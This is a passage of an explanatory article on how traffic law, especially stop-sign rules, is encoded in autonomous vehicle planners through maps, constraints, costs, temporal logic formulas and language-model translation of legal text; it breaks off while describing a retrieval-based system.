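# Encoding traffic law and driving norms in autonomous vehicle planners

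## How an automated car plans, and where a traffic rule can enter

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. The planner is the part of that software that chooses the car's trajectory, which is its planned sequence of positions and speeds over the next few seconds. Legislators wrote traffic law for human readers, who bring experience and common sense to words like "safe" and "reasonable". A planner works on numbers, so engineers have to turn each rule into something it can compute, which takes a good deal of interpretation.

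*Vehicular Safety Applications and Approaches* (2022) describes the standard behavior at a stop sign. The car stops at the line, observes the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians at the intersection, and goes when its turn has come. To program this, engineers also need a test for whether the car has stopped, a maximum distance from the line that still counts as "at" it, and a way to determine whose turn it is.

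### One planning cycle

*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) divides planning into three jobs. Route planning finds a way from start to destination on the road network. Behaviour planning picks a manoeuvre, such as following the car ahead, changing lane or yielding. Trajectory planning computes the actual motion. Unlike route planning, behaviour and trajectory planning depend on what the surrounding cars are doing from moment to moment, so the software has to repeat them constantly.

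Each planning cycle starts with a description of the scene. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the US driverless taxi operator Waymo, describes a model that combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar inputs over time to identify objects and their properties. A map adds information the sensors may miss. *Planning component design*, from the open-source driving system Autoware, lists the planner's inputs: a map with lane shapes and traffic-rule information, detected pedestrians and vehicles, the state of each traffic light, a grid of occupied and hidden areas, and the car's own position, speed and acceleration.

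The system then predicts what other road users will do over the next few seconds. At a stop sign, for instance, it estimates whether the van on the crossing road will slow down or carry on.

The planner then searches for a trajectory. Some planners generate many candidates and score them, others solve an optimisation problem, and many combine the two. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner*, describe a mixed design for the open-source platform of the Chinese company Baidu. The planner lays rows of points across the road ahead, joins the rows with smooth curves, gives each curve a penalty and searches for the chain of curves with the lowest total. This rough path determines on which side the car will pass each obstacle, and a further optimisation smooths it. To set the speed, the planner plots distance along the path against time, marks the regions that other road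 users will occupy, and looks for a speed profile that avoids them. A stop line appears on this plot as a horizontal line that the profile may not cross until the car has come to a standstill. The planner does all this for each candidate lane in parallel and then picks one lane's trajectory.

Control software turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Autoware's trajectories usually cover 10 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, and the Apollo planner looks at least 8 seconds or 200 metres ahead, but the car drives only the first short part of each plan before a new one replaces it. Fan and colleagues want the system to react to an emergency within 100 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres. According to *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another planner, FrenetiX, computes a new trajectory at every control cycle even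 when the old one is still usable. Because plans are replaced so often, the software must keep a record that the car has already stopped at a stop line, or every new plan would make it stop there again.

### The map and the scene

A traffic rule can enter this cycle at six points: the map and scene description, a hard constraint, a cost, the training data or reward, a check on the finished trajectory, and a remote human's answer. Developers can use several at once, and the same stop sign may appear at all six.

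The earliest point at which a traffic rule can enter is the map. In Autoware's tutorial *Stop line*, a map editor selects a stretch of lane, picks "Stop Line" from a panel and clicks where the line belongs. The planner can use a mapped rule before the sign is in any camera's view, but the map lacks signs put up since its last update.

The other way is to detect the sign on the road. Detection keeps up with changes, but a hedge can hide a sign, or the system can misread it. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) mentions a neural network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign after someone has subtly altered the input. The car may then drive through the stop sign even if its planner works perfectly, because the planner is working from an incorrect description of the scene.

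### Hard constraint or cost

A hard constraint is a condition that every trajectory the planner may choose must meet. A cost is a number the planner tries to keep low, so that it can trade a violation against other aims. A planner can combine the two in one problem:

$$\min_{\tau}\; w_1c_1(\tau)+w_2c_2(\tau)+\dots \quad\text{subject to}\quad g_1(\tau)\le 0,\; g_2(\tau)\le 0,\dots$$

Here τ is a trajectory, each *c* is a cost, each *w* is the weight engineers give that cost, and each *g* is a constraint that the trajectory meets when *g* is zero or less.

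The path cost in the Apollo planner has three parts, which penalise sharp bends, closeness to obstacles and distance from the ideal line, usually the lane centre. Fan and colleagues treat traffic regulations as a "non-negotiable hard constraint", while decisions to yield to an obstacle, overtake it or edge round it stay negotiable. But a cost can also work as a prohibition, as their obstacle cost does for collisions. It is zero when the gap between the car and the obstacle is larger than an outer distance, which engineers can adjust to the scenario, and it grows as the gap shrinks below that. Once the gap is smaller than an inner distance, a fixed safety buffer, the cost jumps to a value so large that the planner can treat the path as infeasible.

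For the stop sign as a hard constraint there is working code, which Autoware's *Stop Line* documents. The module does the following:

- It finds where the planned path crosses the stop line in the map.
- It steps back from there by a safety margin plus the distance to the car's front end, and sets a stop point.
- It sets every planned speed beyond the stop point to zero.
- It lifts the zero once the car has halted at the stop point for a required number of seconds.

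A constraint prevents the planner from crossing a stop line to save time, but it doesn't specify what the planner should do when no trajectory meets every condition. That can happen at an ordinary junction. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 24 metres to stop. If its cameras first detect a half-hidden stop sign at 15 metres, the car can't stop before the line at that rate of braking, so the engineers need to have decided beforehand what it should do instead.

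A planner can treat the stop sign as a cost by penalising speed at the line. Suppose the penalty is $wv^2$, where *v* is the speed at the line and *w* is the penalty's weight, and each extra metre per second saves time worth *b*. The planner then minimises $wv^2-bv$, and the minimum lies at $v=b/(2w)$, which is never zero. With *b* = 2 and *w* = 1, the car rolls through at 1 metre per second, and raising *w* to 10 only slows it to 0.1. If the penalty is $wv$ instead, the car stops once *w* exceeds *b*, because the penalty for moving at any speed then outweighs the time saved. The shape of a penalty therefore matters as well as its size. A cost lets the car break the rule when keeping it would be worse, such as when it must clear the way for an ambulance, but it may also let the car break the rule to save two seconds.

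### Training, checks and remote staff

A learned planner gets its behaviour from training on driving data or simulated reward, and may contain no code about stop signs. Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrafficSignBench* that planners trained on expert demonstrations learn compliance only implicitly, and that the demonstrations contain few of the awkward cases. If the drivers in the data rolled through stop signs, the planner can learn to do the same. Rewards let developers encode a rule more deliberately. Waymo trains its driving model in simulation with rewards and penalties, and a developer could add a penalty for each stop line the simulated car crosses without stopping.

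Training is attractive for the parts of driving that are hard to code by hand, and Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* lists merging and giving way among them. A rule built into the training data or reward can apply in situations that nobody thought to write down, but it is no longer in a definite place in the software where an engineer can read and correct it.

A developer can also leave the planner unchanged and check the trajectories it produces. Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface* describes a design in which one or more generators propose trajectories and a selector processes them in two steps. A safety gate removes every trajectory that fails a check, and a ranking step then scores the rest. The gate acts as a hard constraint and the ranking as a cost, but both apply later in the cycle, after the trajectories have been generated. The built-in checks cover the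 vehicle's limits, map boundaries that the car may not cross, traffic lights and crosswalks. They do not cover stop signs, which a developer would have to add with a plugin. According to Autoware's *Architecture 2.0*, release 2.0.0 contains the selector but does not yet launch it.

A simpler check does run, and Autoware's *Planning Validator* describes it as the last module before control. It tests the age and shape of the trajectory and looks for collisions at intersections and with vehicles approaching from behind. When a trajectory fails, the module can fall back on the last valid one, but by default it passes the faulty one on unchanged, so validation does not necessarily stop a faulty plan.

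Waymo also has a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories from its learned model. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, argued against trusting a single learned system because even the best AI models still hallucinate. He is not neutral, since Waymo's competitors are pursuing such systems. Software that checks behaviour against formal rules while the car drives is called a runtime monitor. It can check trajectories from any planner, but only after the planner has produced them. If it rejects a plan that runs a stop sign, another part of the system must supply a better one.

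The last way a rule can enter is through a human operator. Autoware's design lets an operator, in the car or at a distance, approve a manoeuvre such as a lane change or the entry into an intersection after seeing the planned path. At a stop sign, this might help when a lorry has knocked the sign flat, or when a road worker holds up a stop paddle and then waves the car on. A remote operator can judge a scene that no engineer foresaw, but the answer takes time, and the operator may misread the scene or the rule.

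### Law, duty of care, custom and specification

"Stop at the sign" can refer to four different standards, and a car can meet one while failing another.

Written law consists of the traffic code and courts' interpretations of it. US stop-sign statutes generally require drivers to stop completely and then yield, but don't specify how many seconds to stop. Other provisions are vaguer. Manas and colleagues, for example, question what distance counts as safe under the duty to "maintain a safe distance". Researchers have written many such provisions in temporal logic, a formal language for stating conditions that must hold always, eventually, at an earlier time or within a time limit.

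The duty of care is the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's acts could harm others. It applies in addition to specific traffic rules, so a driver who has stopped correctly and has priority still must not pull out in front of a truck that is clearly not going to slow down. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is Mobileye's attempt to quantify this kind of care with a mathematical model of the distances a careful driver keeps.

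Driving custom is what drivers commonly do and expect of each other, whether or not the law requires it. Some customs, such as the rolling stop, are illegal. At a four-way stop, people edge forward to show that they mean to go. Manas and colleagues warn that an automated car that never does this might sit there forever, though creeping into the intersection too early can be a violation.

An engineering specification is the set of numbers and conditions that developers write for their own software. Autoware's stop-line module has parameters for how long the car must stand, how long it must be motionless before it counts as stopped, and how far from the line it may be. The distance parameter allows for the limits of the car's controls and has no legal basis. For example, if a car with imprecise controls needs half a metre to halt once it starts rolling, and it has stopped 0.3 metres short of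 the line, moving closer would take it over the line, so the module accepts the original stop.

Specifications also split the law across modules. The stop-line module uses only the map and doesn't consider other vehicles, while a separate intersection module handles giving way. A car can meet the stop-line specification and still break the law if the map puts the line a metre too far forward. A car that pulls away after one second, when the engineers specified three, fails the specification but can still be driving lawfully.

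### Driver assistance and driverless operation

In driver assistance, software steers, brakes or accelerates while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. In driverless operation, nobody in the car has to do either. The industry describes automation using levels defined by the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the software controls both steering and speed under a driver's supervision. At Level 4, it drives without a human to fall back on, but only within an operational design domain, a defined set of conditions such as an area, a type of road or a range of weather.

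Tesla's owner's manual page *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* describes a beta driver-assistance feature that slows the car for stop signs while cruise control or Autosteer (Tesla's steering assistance) is on. Webb, Smith and colleagues class the Waymo system as Level 4 in *Waymo's safety methodologies and safety readiness determinations*.

If assistance software misses a stop sign, the driver is supposed to brake. In a driverless car, there is only the planner, its checks and perhaps a remote worker. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle defects and recalls, has dealt with recalls of both kinds of system. In US law, a recall is a manufacturer's formal remedy for a safety defect, and it may be a software update. Tesla's 2022 recall over rolling stops concerned driver assistance, while Waymo's recall over school buses concerned cars with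 nobody at the wheel.

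## Translating traffic law into temporal logic

Researchers formalize traffic law by turning provisions written for people into formulas that software can evaluate on a trajectory. Most use temporal logic because traffic rules often prescribe a sequence, such as stopping before driving on. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) describe four steps. They extract a rule from legal sources, restate it in precise everyday language, define the functions and predicates it needs, and combine these into a formula. They also have to choose numerical thresholds, and they test the finished formulas on recorded traffic. Developers can use a formula to check real or simulated drives or, as *Formal methods to comply with rules* (2023) describes, to generate driving strategies.

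### Choosing and interpreting a provision

Researchers usually begin with one type of road. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) covered only passenger cars on German dual carriageways, and left out parking, indicator signals, limited visibility and all rules about pedestrians or cyclists. They split each rule in the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO), Germany's road traffic regulations, into a premise, which describes when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which describes what the driver must do. They included statutory exceptions in the premise, then broke both parts into statements that software can evaluate.

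The statute alone often doesn't settle what a rule means. The StVO doesn't define overtaking. An earlier formalization defined it as changing lanes, passing a vehicle and moving back, but Esterle and colleagues cite a 1968 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice under which passing is enough. Under the earlier definition, the ban on overtaking on the right would not have covered a car that stayed in the right-hand lane and passed vehicles to its left.

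The StVO also requires an overtaking driver to go "substantially" faster than the other vehicle. A court put the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues had no figure for cars, so they used 10 km/h for cars too, although another court might not accept that.

Maierhofer and colleagues combined the StVO with court decisions, a legal commentary, advice from lawyers and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty on which many national codes are based. Lawyers can check their everyday-language version of each rule without reading logic. Rizaldi and Althoff (2015), in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, had worked from the Vienna Convention, which Maierhofer and colleagues find less concrete than national law. Rizaldi and Althoff, who were interested in liability, argue that a vehicle cannot be held responsible for a collision if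 engineers can prove that it always satisfies the formalized rules. This claim is too strong for a partial set of rules, because a driver who obeys all of them can still breach the general duty of care.

### Predicates and thresholds

A predicate is a true-or-false statement about the scene that software can evaluate, such as "the car is at a standstill". Researchers build predicates from the map and the vehicles' positions, speeds and accelerations.

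A predicate for standstill has to allow for noise in measured speed, because a tracking system may report 0.04 metres per second for a parked car. If the predicate required exactly zero, the software would count many proper stops as violations. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore count a car as stationary when its measured speed is within a small margin of zero. Their interstate paper set the margin at 0.01 metres per second. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) raised it to 0.1. Neither number comes from the law, and the choice affects which cars pass, since a small margin can fail a stopped car and a large one can pass a car that is still rolling.

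For other predicates, researchers have to invent more of the definition. The StVO relaxes some lane rules when traffic is dense, but Esterle and colleagues found no density figure that an automated car could use. They defined traffic as dense when at least eight other vehicles are within 20 metres.

The distance to the car ahead shows how much the numbers can matter. Under the StVO, a driver must be able to pull up safely even if the vehicle in front suddenly brakes. Maierhofer and colleagues turn this into a minimum distance:

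$$d_{\text{safe}}=v\,t_d+\frac{v^2}{2a}-\frac{v_p^2}{2a_p}$$

Here *v* is the speed of the following car and $v_p$ the speed of the car ahead, *a* and $a_p$ are their maximum decelerations, and $t_d$ is the follower's reaction time. The first term is the distance the follower covers before it starts to brake. The second is its braking distance, and the third is that of the car ahead. With their values of 10 and 10.5 metres per second squared for *a* and $a_p$ and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, two cars at 130 km/h need a gap of about 14 metres. If the reaction time is one second, as Esterle and colleagues chose, the gap required under the same sentence of the StVO grows to about 39 metres.

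Programmers can also easily make mistakes when coding such definitions. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, reduced that risk with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They first codified the rules abstractly, leaving terms like "safe distance" open. They then gave each term a concrete definition, verified it in Isabelle and used Isabelle to generate the monitoring code. This gives good grounds to trust that the code follows the definitions, but it can't show that a judge would define "safe distance" the same way.

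### The temporal operators

Temporal operators turn predicates into statements about a whole trajectory. If the software samples the trajectory at regular steps, the main operators have these meanings:

- $G\,\varphi$ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.
- $F\,\varphi$ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- $X\,\varphi$ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
- $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.
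- $O\,\varphi$ ("once"): φ holds now or held at some earlier step.

The usual logical signs connect the parts: ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and ⇒ for "if … then".

A subscript adds a time bound. For example, $F_{[0,5]}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at some point within the next five seconds, $G_{[0,3]}\,\varphi$ means that it holds throughout the next three seconds, and $O_{[0,10]}\,\varphi$ means that it held at some point in the last ten seconds.

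The three logics in common use differ mainly in how they treat time and numbers. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) traces temporal logic to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses only the order of events. It can require a car to stop before crossing a line, but it cannot directly require a three-second stop. An engineer could chain some thirty "next" operators at steps of 0.1 seconds, but would have to rewrite the formula whenever the sampling rate changed. Metric temporal logic (MTL), from 1990, adds time bounds. Gressenbuch and Althoff attribute the move to MTL in traffic research to LTL's limited notion of time. Signal temporal logic (STL), from 2004, also has time bounds, and its predicates are inequalities on measured quantities, such as $v\le 0.1$, so an engineer can calculate how far a trajectory is from breaking or keeping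 a rule.

LTL was enough for Esterle and colleagues because a rule such as the ban on passing on the right depends only on the order of positions: first behind, then alongside, then in front. Maierhofer and colleagues needed MTL because some of their rules set time limits. For example, when another car cuts in, their safe-distance rule gives the driver three seconds to restore the gap. They express this limit with a time-bounded "once".

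### The stop-sign formula

In the StVO, the stop sign (sign 206) requires drivers to stop and give way. Maierhofer and colleagues cover giving way with a separate priority rule. Their rule for stopping requires a car to have stood in front of the stop line for at least a set time before it enters the intersection. The legal text they give for the sign doesn't specify a number of seconds. They use three seconds, which the user can change.

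In its simplest form, the rule is:

$$G\big(\text{cross}\Rightarrow O(\text{zone}\wedge\text{standstill})\big)$$

This means that at all times, if the car crosses the line, then it was once at a standstill in the zone before it. The published formula adds the waiting time and two conditions on when the rule applies. With shortened names for the predicates, it is:

$$G\Big((\text{cross}\wedge\text{sign}\wedge\neg\text{light})\Rightarrow O\big(G_{[0,3]}(\text{zone}\wedge\text{standstill})\big)\Big)$$

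The predicates have the following definitions:

- "Zone" is true when the stop line is ahead of the car and less than 1 metre away.
- "Cross" is true when "zone" is true now and false at the next step.
- "Sign" is true when a stop sign applies to the car's lane.
- "Light" is true when a working traffic light controls the intersection.
- "Standstill" is true when the measured speed is between −0.1 and 0.1 metres per second.

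Suppose a car halts 0.6 metres before the line at second 10, pulls away at 13.5 and crosses at 14.5. At the moment of crossing, the software looks for an earlier moment when the car began a stop of at least three seconds in the zone. It finds second 10, so the car has kept the rule. If the car had pulled away at second 12, the software would find no such moment and would report a violation. At all steps other than the crossing, "cross" is false, and an "if … then" statement with a false first half counts as true.

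That last convention can miss a violation. The zone is only 1 metre deep, and if the software samples every 0.1 seconds, a car at 54 km/h moves 1.5 metres between samples and can pass through the zone without being sampled inside it. "Cross" then never becomes true, so under a literal reading of the formula, a car that ran the sign at full speed is compliant. Engineers can prevent this with faster sampling or a deeper zone.

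The "once" operator has no time bound here, and "zone" doesn't specify which stop line is meant, so a car that stopped properly at one junction would satisfy the formula at the next without stopping again. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each scenario contains only one intersection, and suggest updating the scenario frequently in a real car. A monitor that runs for a whole trip would have to restart at every junction.

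Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, present an LTL version of the British rule. Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code requires drivers to stop behind the line at a junction with a stop sign, and to wait for a safe gap in the traffic before moving off. With shortened names, the formula is:

$$\text{stop sign}\Rightarrow G\big(\text{stop}\;U\;(\text{gap}\wedge(\text{gap}\;U\;\text{enter}))\big)$$

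Unlike the German formula, this one includes giving way, but it doesn't always require the car to stop. Under the standard meaning of "until", the first half doesn't have to hold at all if the second half is already true. A car that finds a safe gap on arrival, and still has one when it enters, satisfies the formula without stopping, as if the stop sign were a give-way sign. The mistake is easy to miss because "stop until there is a gap" sounds right in English. A "once at a standstill" condition like the one in the German formula would fix it.

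### Robustness

So far each formula is either true or false. Robustness measures by how much a trajectory satisfies a formula (positive values) or violates it (negative values). For the predicate $v\le 0.1$, the robustness is $0.1-v$. In a larger formula, "and" takes the lowest robustness of its parts, "or" takes the highest, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the lowest robustness over time, while "eventually" and "once" take the highest.

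In an illustrative example with a threshold of 0.1 metres per second, a car whose lowest speed in the zone was 0.8 has a robustness of 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. A car whose lowest speed was 8 metres per second scores −7.9. Both broke the rule, but the second score is much lower because that car drove straight through, while the first made a rolling stop. A car that stops completely scores 0.1, the highest possible score.

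With the waiting time included, the software finds the highest speed in each three-second window and takes the lowest of these values. If a car halts for one second and then moves off, so that every window contains a moment at 0.5 metres per second or more, its robustness is at best 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, even though its lowest speed was zero.

A planner can use such numbers to improve a trajectory because they show whether a small change reduces the violation, which a plain "false" does not. Manas and colleagues also see a use for them in laws that require a "sufficient" distance, because the number shows how much margin the car has. However, the full stop-sign formula combines a distance in metres with a speed in metres per second. Taking the lower of the two makes little sense until engineers have scaled them, and the scaling affects the result. Esterle, Maierhofer and their colleagues avoid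 this problem in their tests on recorded traffic because they only check whether a driver kept each rule.

### How recorded drivers did

Maierhofer and colleagues checked several seconds of driving by each of more than 2,500 vehicles against their interstate rules. Nearly all the vehicles came from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. For the 2022 paper they used drone recordings of two German intersections. Esterle and colleagues replayed recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China. They converted each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as it receives the predicates' values and so detects when a driver breaks the rule.

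| Formalized rule | Recorded traffic | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Safe distance to vehicles ahead | German motorways | 37% of vehicles |
| Speed limits | German motorways | 22% of vehicles |
| No unnecessary braking | German motorways | 5% of vehicles |
| No driving faster than traffic to the left | German motorways | under 1% of vehicles |
| Any of the eight rules tested | German motorways | 63% of vehicles |
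| Three-second stop at a stop sign | Two German intersections | about 10% of vehicles |
| Zipper merge (taking turns where a lane ends) | Merging traffic, Germany and China | about 1% and over 2% of vehicles |
| Safe distance to the vehicle ahead | Merging traffic, Germany and China | about 8% and 4% of the time |
| Safe distance to the vehicle behind when changing lane | Merging traffic, Germany and China | about a quarter of lane changes |

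The 63% figure for German motorway drivers can include violations too small or brief to deserve a fine. The speed rule has no tolerance, so a car that exceeds the limit by a fraction of a kilometre per hour breaks it. A vehicle fails the distance rule if it is too close at any moment, for example when it approaches a slow truck just before pulling out. Esterle and colleagues measured the share of time spent in violation, which is probably one reason their figure is so much lower, although their roads and parameters also differed.

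Still, many drivers do seem to follow too closely. More than a third of vehicles failed the motorway test, even though it generously assumed nearly equal braking for both cars and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which is faster than people normally manage.

The stop-sign figure, by contrast, overstates compliance. About 90% of vehicles kept the rule, but most vehicles in the recordings never passed the stop sign, and the formula counts them as compliant. If fewer than half of the vehicles faced the sign, the roughly 10% that broke the rule are at least about a fifth of those that faced it. Maierhofer and colleagues attribute the violations to drivers who rolled through slowly or stopped on the line or just after it. The formula would also fail a driver who stopped completely for one second, although the text of the sign doesn't forbid such a short stop.

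Esterle and colleagues deal with this dilution by also calculating violations over only the time when a rule's premise was true. They suggest that a rate close to 100% would probably mean an error in the formula, and replaying the recordings did help them find errors in their predicates. Their results for China are weak evidence of lawbreaking there, because the rules are German. Chinese drivers broke the rule on overtaking speed much more often, but China's regulations and its drivers' idea of a "significant" speed difference may differ from those in Germany.

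A low violation rate is weak evidence too. All the motorway vehicles obeyed the rules on stopping, reversing and forming an emergency lane, but none of those situations occurred in the recordings. To fill such gaps, Maierhofer and colleagues built test scenes by hand for the intersection rules, including one in which a car ignores another's right of way.

Recorded traffic can therefore reveal gross mistakes in a formula, but it can't confirm that the formula matches the law. If engineers loosened the standstill threshold until nearly every driver passed, the formula would treat rolling stops as legal.

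### Can vague legal terms become formulas?

*On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (Prakken, 2017) examines how far Dutch traffic law has features known to make law hard to model, such as exceptions, conflicts between rules, changes in the law, vagueness and "open texture". A term has open texture when nobody can settle in advance all the cases it covers. "Reasonable" is an example, because whether it was reasonable to pull out may depend on the weather, the visibility, what the other driver seemed to be doing and how a judge weighs them together.

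A formula can leave out exceptions that the law allows. The StVO forbids driving so slowly "without good reason" that it impedes traffic. In their motorway rules, Maierhofer and colleagues formalize this as a ban on driving 15 metres per second (54 km/h) or more below the highest permitted or suggested speed, unless there is a slow vehicle ahead. They assume 132 km/h where there is no speed limit, so a car alone on such a stretch breaks the rule at 78 km/h. A driver heading slowly to the next exit with a failing engine probably has a good reason, but the formula has no exception for this.

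Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic rules are imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence, whereas an automated car records the scene and can measure it exactly. This is a fair point about distances and speeds, but exact measurement doesn't help much with a term like "good reason", which is hard to apply even when everyone agrees on the facts.

Courts have also turned some vague terms into numbers, as with the 10 km/h for overtaking trucks. Where they have not, engineers can keep the formula separate from the definitions of its terms, as Rizaldi and colleagues did. Someone still has to choose the first definition, but if a court later decides that a safe distance is longer, engineers only have to change one predicate.

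Another option is to choose a threshold cautious enough to satisfy any plausible reading of the law. A car that stays 60 metres from the vehicle ahead, where courts might accept 40, does not risk following too closely. This works when the law sets a limit in only one direction. A car that waits at a stop sign for a ten-second gap in traffic will not pull out too early, but it may hold up everyone behind it, which the law can also penalise.

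Some researchers use logics designed for legal reasoning. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a model of the overtaking rules in Queensland, Australia. The model uses defeasible logic, in which one rule can override another, and its developers tested it on simulated overtaking manoeuvres with the help of experts. Defeasible logic handles exceptions well, but someone still has to decide what counts as "safe".

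Prakken's objection is thus strongest for terms that require a judgment about reasons or blame. For terms that mainly concern distance, speed or time, a threshold can be a defensible interpretation, as long as nobody treats it as the law itself.

### How much of a traffic code has a formal version?

Schwammberger and Alves want to build a Digital Highway Code, a machine-readable version of the rules for human drivers. The UK Highway Code has 14 rules on road junctions, and their 2021 paper formalizes three of them. They found LTL insufficient because a "safe gap" is a piece of road as well as a moment in time, so their logic also describes space. In a later paper, a car waiting at a junction has a safe gap when there is free road between it and the intersection, followed by free space on the intersection large enough for the car. The paper does not yet specify the required size, because it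 depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes.

*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022) turns rules 170 and 171 into timed automata, which are diagrams of states with clocks attached. For the stop sign, the car starts away from the junction, arrives at it, and may enter only after it has registered the sign and the solid white line and found a safe gap. The act of stopping is still abstract. Alves and Schwammberger plan to run several of these automata together and search for rules that contradict each other. They also point out that some rules, such as the ban on checking a phone while driving, become pointless for automated cars, and that a car needs a fallback for signs it can't read because of dirt or graffiti. The paper is a research preview, so it contains no test results.

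In *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process*, Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues (2022) propose a more modest approach that could cover more rules sooner. They test in simulation only the clauses of a rule that software can check objectively. Some conditions must hold throughout a drive, and others at, before or after a particular moment. For example, one check for a left turn is whether the car was already indicating when it passed a certain point.

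No published work described here comes close to covering a whole traffic code. Maierhofer and colleagues set out nine rules for interstates in their first paper and five for intersections in their second, with longer lists online, and Esterle and colleagues formalized six. In their 2025 survey, Manas and colleagues call encoding all of traffic law arduous and observe that researchers often start with a subset, such as highway driving or basic intersections. They also mention a prototype database of traffic regulations for automated vehicles that the US Federal Highway Administration began developing in 2021.

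Researchers can't simply combine the existing sets of formulas, because they use different logics and the same word can have different thresholds, as "standstill" does in the two papers by Maierhofer and colleagues. The intersection rules also assume a clear view and leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and police officers' signals, so a car in a city would regularly meet situations they don't cover. Each extension needs legal research, new predicates and new tests. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) tries to speed up this work by having a large language model write the formulas.

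## Using language models to derive rules from the traffic code

A large language model is a neural network trained on text, so it can process a traffic code as legislators wrote it. Developers use this in two ways. In the first, the model translates provisions into formulas before the car drives, and people check the formulas. For a stop sign, the result would be a formula like that of Maierhofer and colleagues, and the car would never process the legal text. In the second, software looks up the provisions that apply to the current scene, and a model reasons from their wording. At a stop sign, the software would retrieve the duty to stop, and perhaps a duty to give way to pedestrians, and the model would compare each possible manoeuvre with them.

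### Translating provisions in advance

*TR2MTL*, from 2024, is an early attempt to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic with a language model. Manas and colleagues give a general-purpose model an instruction, a list of permitted operators and two worked examples. Each example contains a rule, reasoning that splits the rule into parts, and the finished formula. The model then writes the reasoning and formula for a new rule, and a parser checks the formula's grammar. To reduce random variation, they run the model five times per rule and take the most common answer.

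They tested this on 50 rules from the German StVO and the Vienna Convention, for which they had prepared reference formulas. With OpenAI's GPT-4, 73% of the translations were correct, compared with 44% without the worked reasoning. All of GPT-4's formulas were grammatical, so a parser can't catch its mistakes. The most common were wrong logical connectives, followed by wrong predicates. One rule, for example, requires drivers to give way "at roundabouts and crossroads". The formula needs "or", because no car is at both at once and a formula with "and" would never apply. Only the GPT models got this right.

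The test also used easier text than the real law. The StVO requires drivers to keep to a speed at which they have constant control of the vehicle. Manas and colleagues replaced phrases like this with concrete terms, such as a speed below the maximum limit, before giving the text to the model. On an icy road, staying below the limit is a much weaker requirement than keeping constant control.

Even the reference formulas need checking. One entry states that a car passes a stop line if the line is in front of it now and no longer in front at the next step. The printed formula is the converse, that if the car passes the line, then the line was in front and no longer is. A monitor with only this formula could detect that the line is now behind the car without having to conclude that the car crossed it, and a rule about stopping before crossing would then never take effect.

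In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) worked with harder material, 20 rules that German courts have derived from the solid white line. They used GPT-4.1 to translate these into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. Their prompt tells the model to identify who does what under which conditions, then describe the road scene implicit in the rule, before writing the code. For a ban on overtaking via the oncoming lane, for instance, the model has to add that the line separates two directions of traffic.

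This method translated 15 rules correctly, compared with 12 for a simpler prompt with 19 examples and 11 for a version that first put the rules into a restricted form of English. All three methods failed on a rule that forbids drivers from starting to overtake where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line.

Zin and colleagues also found problems that better prompting did not solve. The model often wrote a predicate for "safe distance" without specifying what distance is safe. It tended to turn rules like "stop until the light turns green" into fixed prohibitions, because Prolog has no built-in temporal operators. A stop sign would raise the same difficulty. The model captured many exceptions introduced by "unless", but did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules takes precedence.

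Checking by hand takes up much of the time that translation saves, so some researchers automate part of it. In *Driving, Fast or Slow?*, Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2026) use one language model to write a logic program and another to check whether it matches the rule, while a compiler checks the syntax. The first model revises the program until it passes both checks. This takes about 21 seconds on average, and the finished program can evaluate a scene about twice a second. However, the two language models may misread a rule in the same way.

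The program assumes that other road users mostly obey the law and adjusts predictions of what they will do accordingly. It doesn't plan a car's path. On recordings of nearly 25,000 road users, it reduced overall prediction errors by 0.3% at most, with gains of up to about 2% for pedestrians and slightly worse results in a few categories. These figures are weak evidence about the quality of the translation, because real drivers break rules and a separate network switches the program off where it is unlikely to help.

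### Retrieving the law for the current scene

Retrieval avoids the need to write a formula for every provision. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Driving with Regulation*, built an early system of this kind:

- GPT-4o, a model that accepts images as well as text, describes the camera images and writes a short search query.
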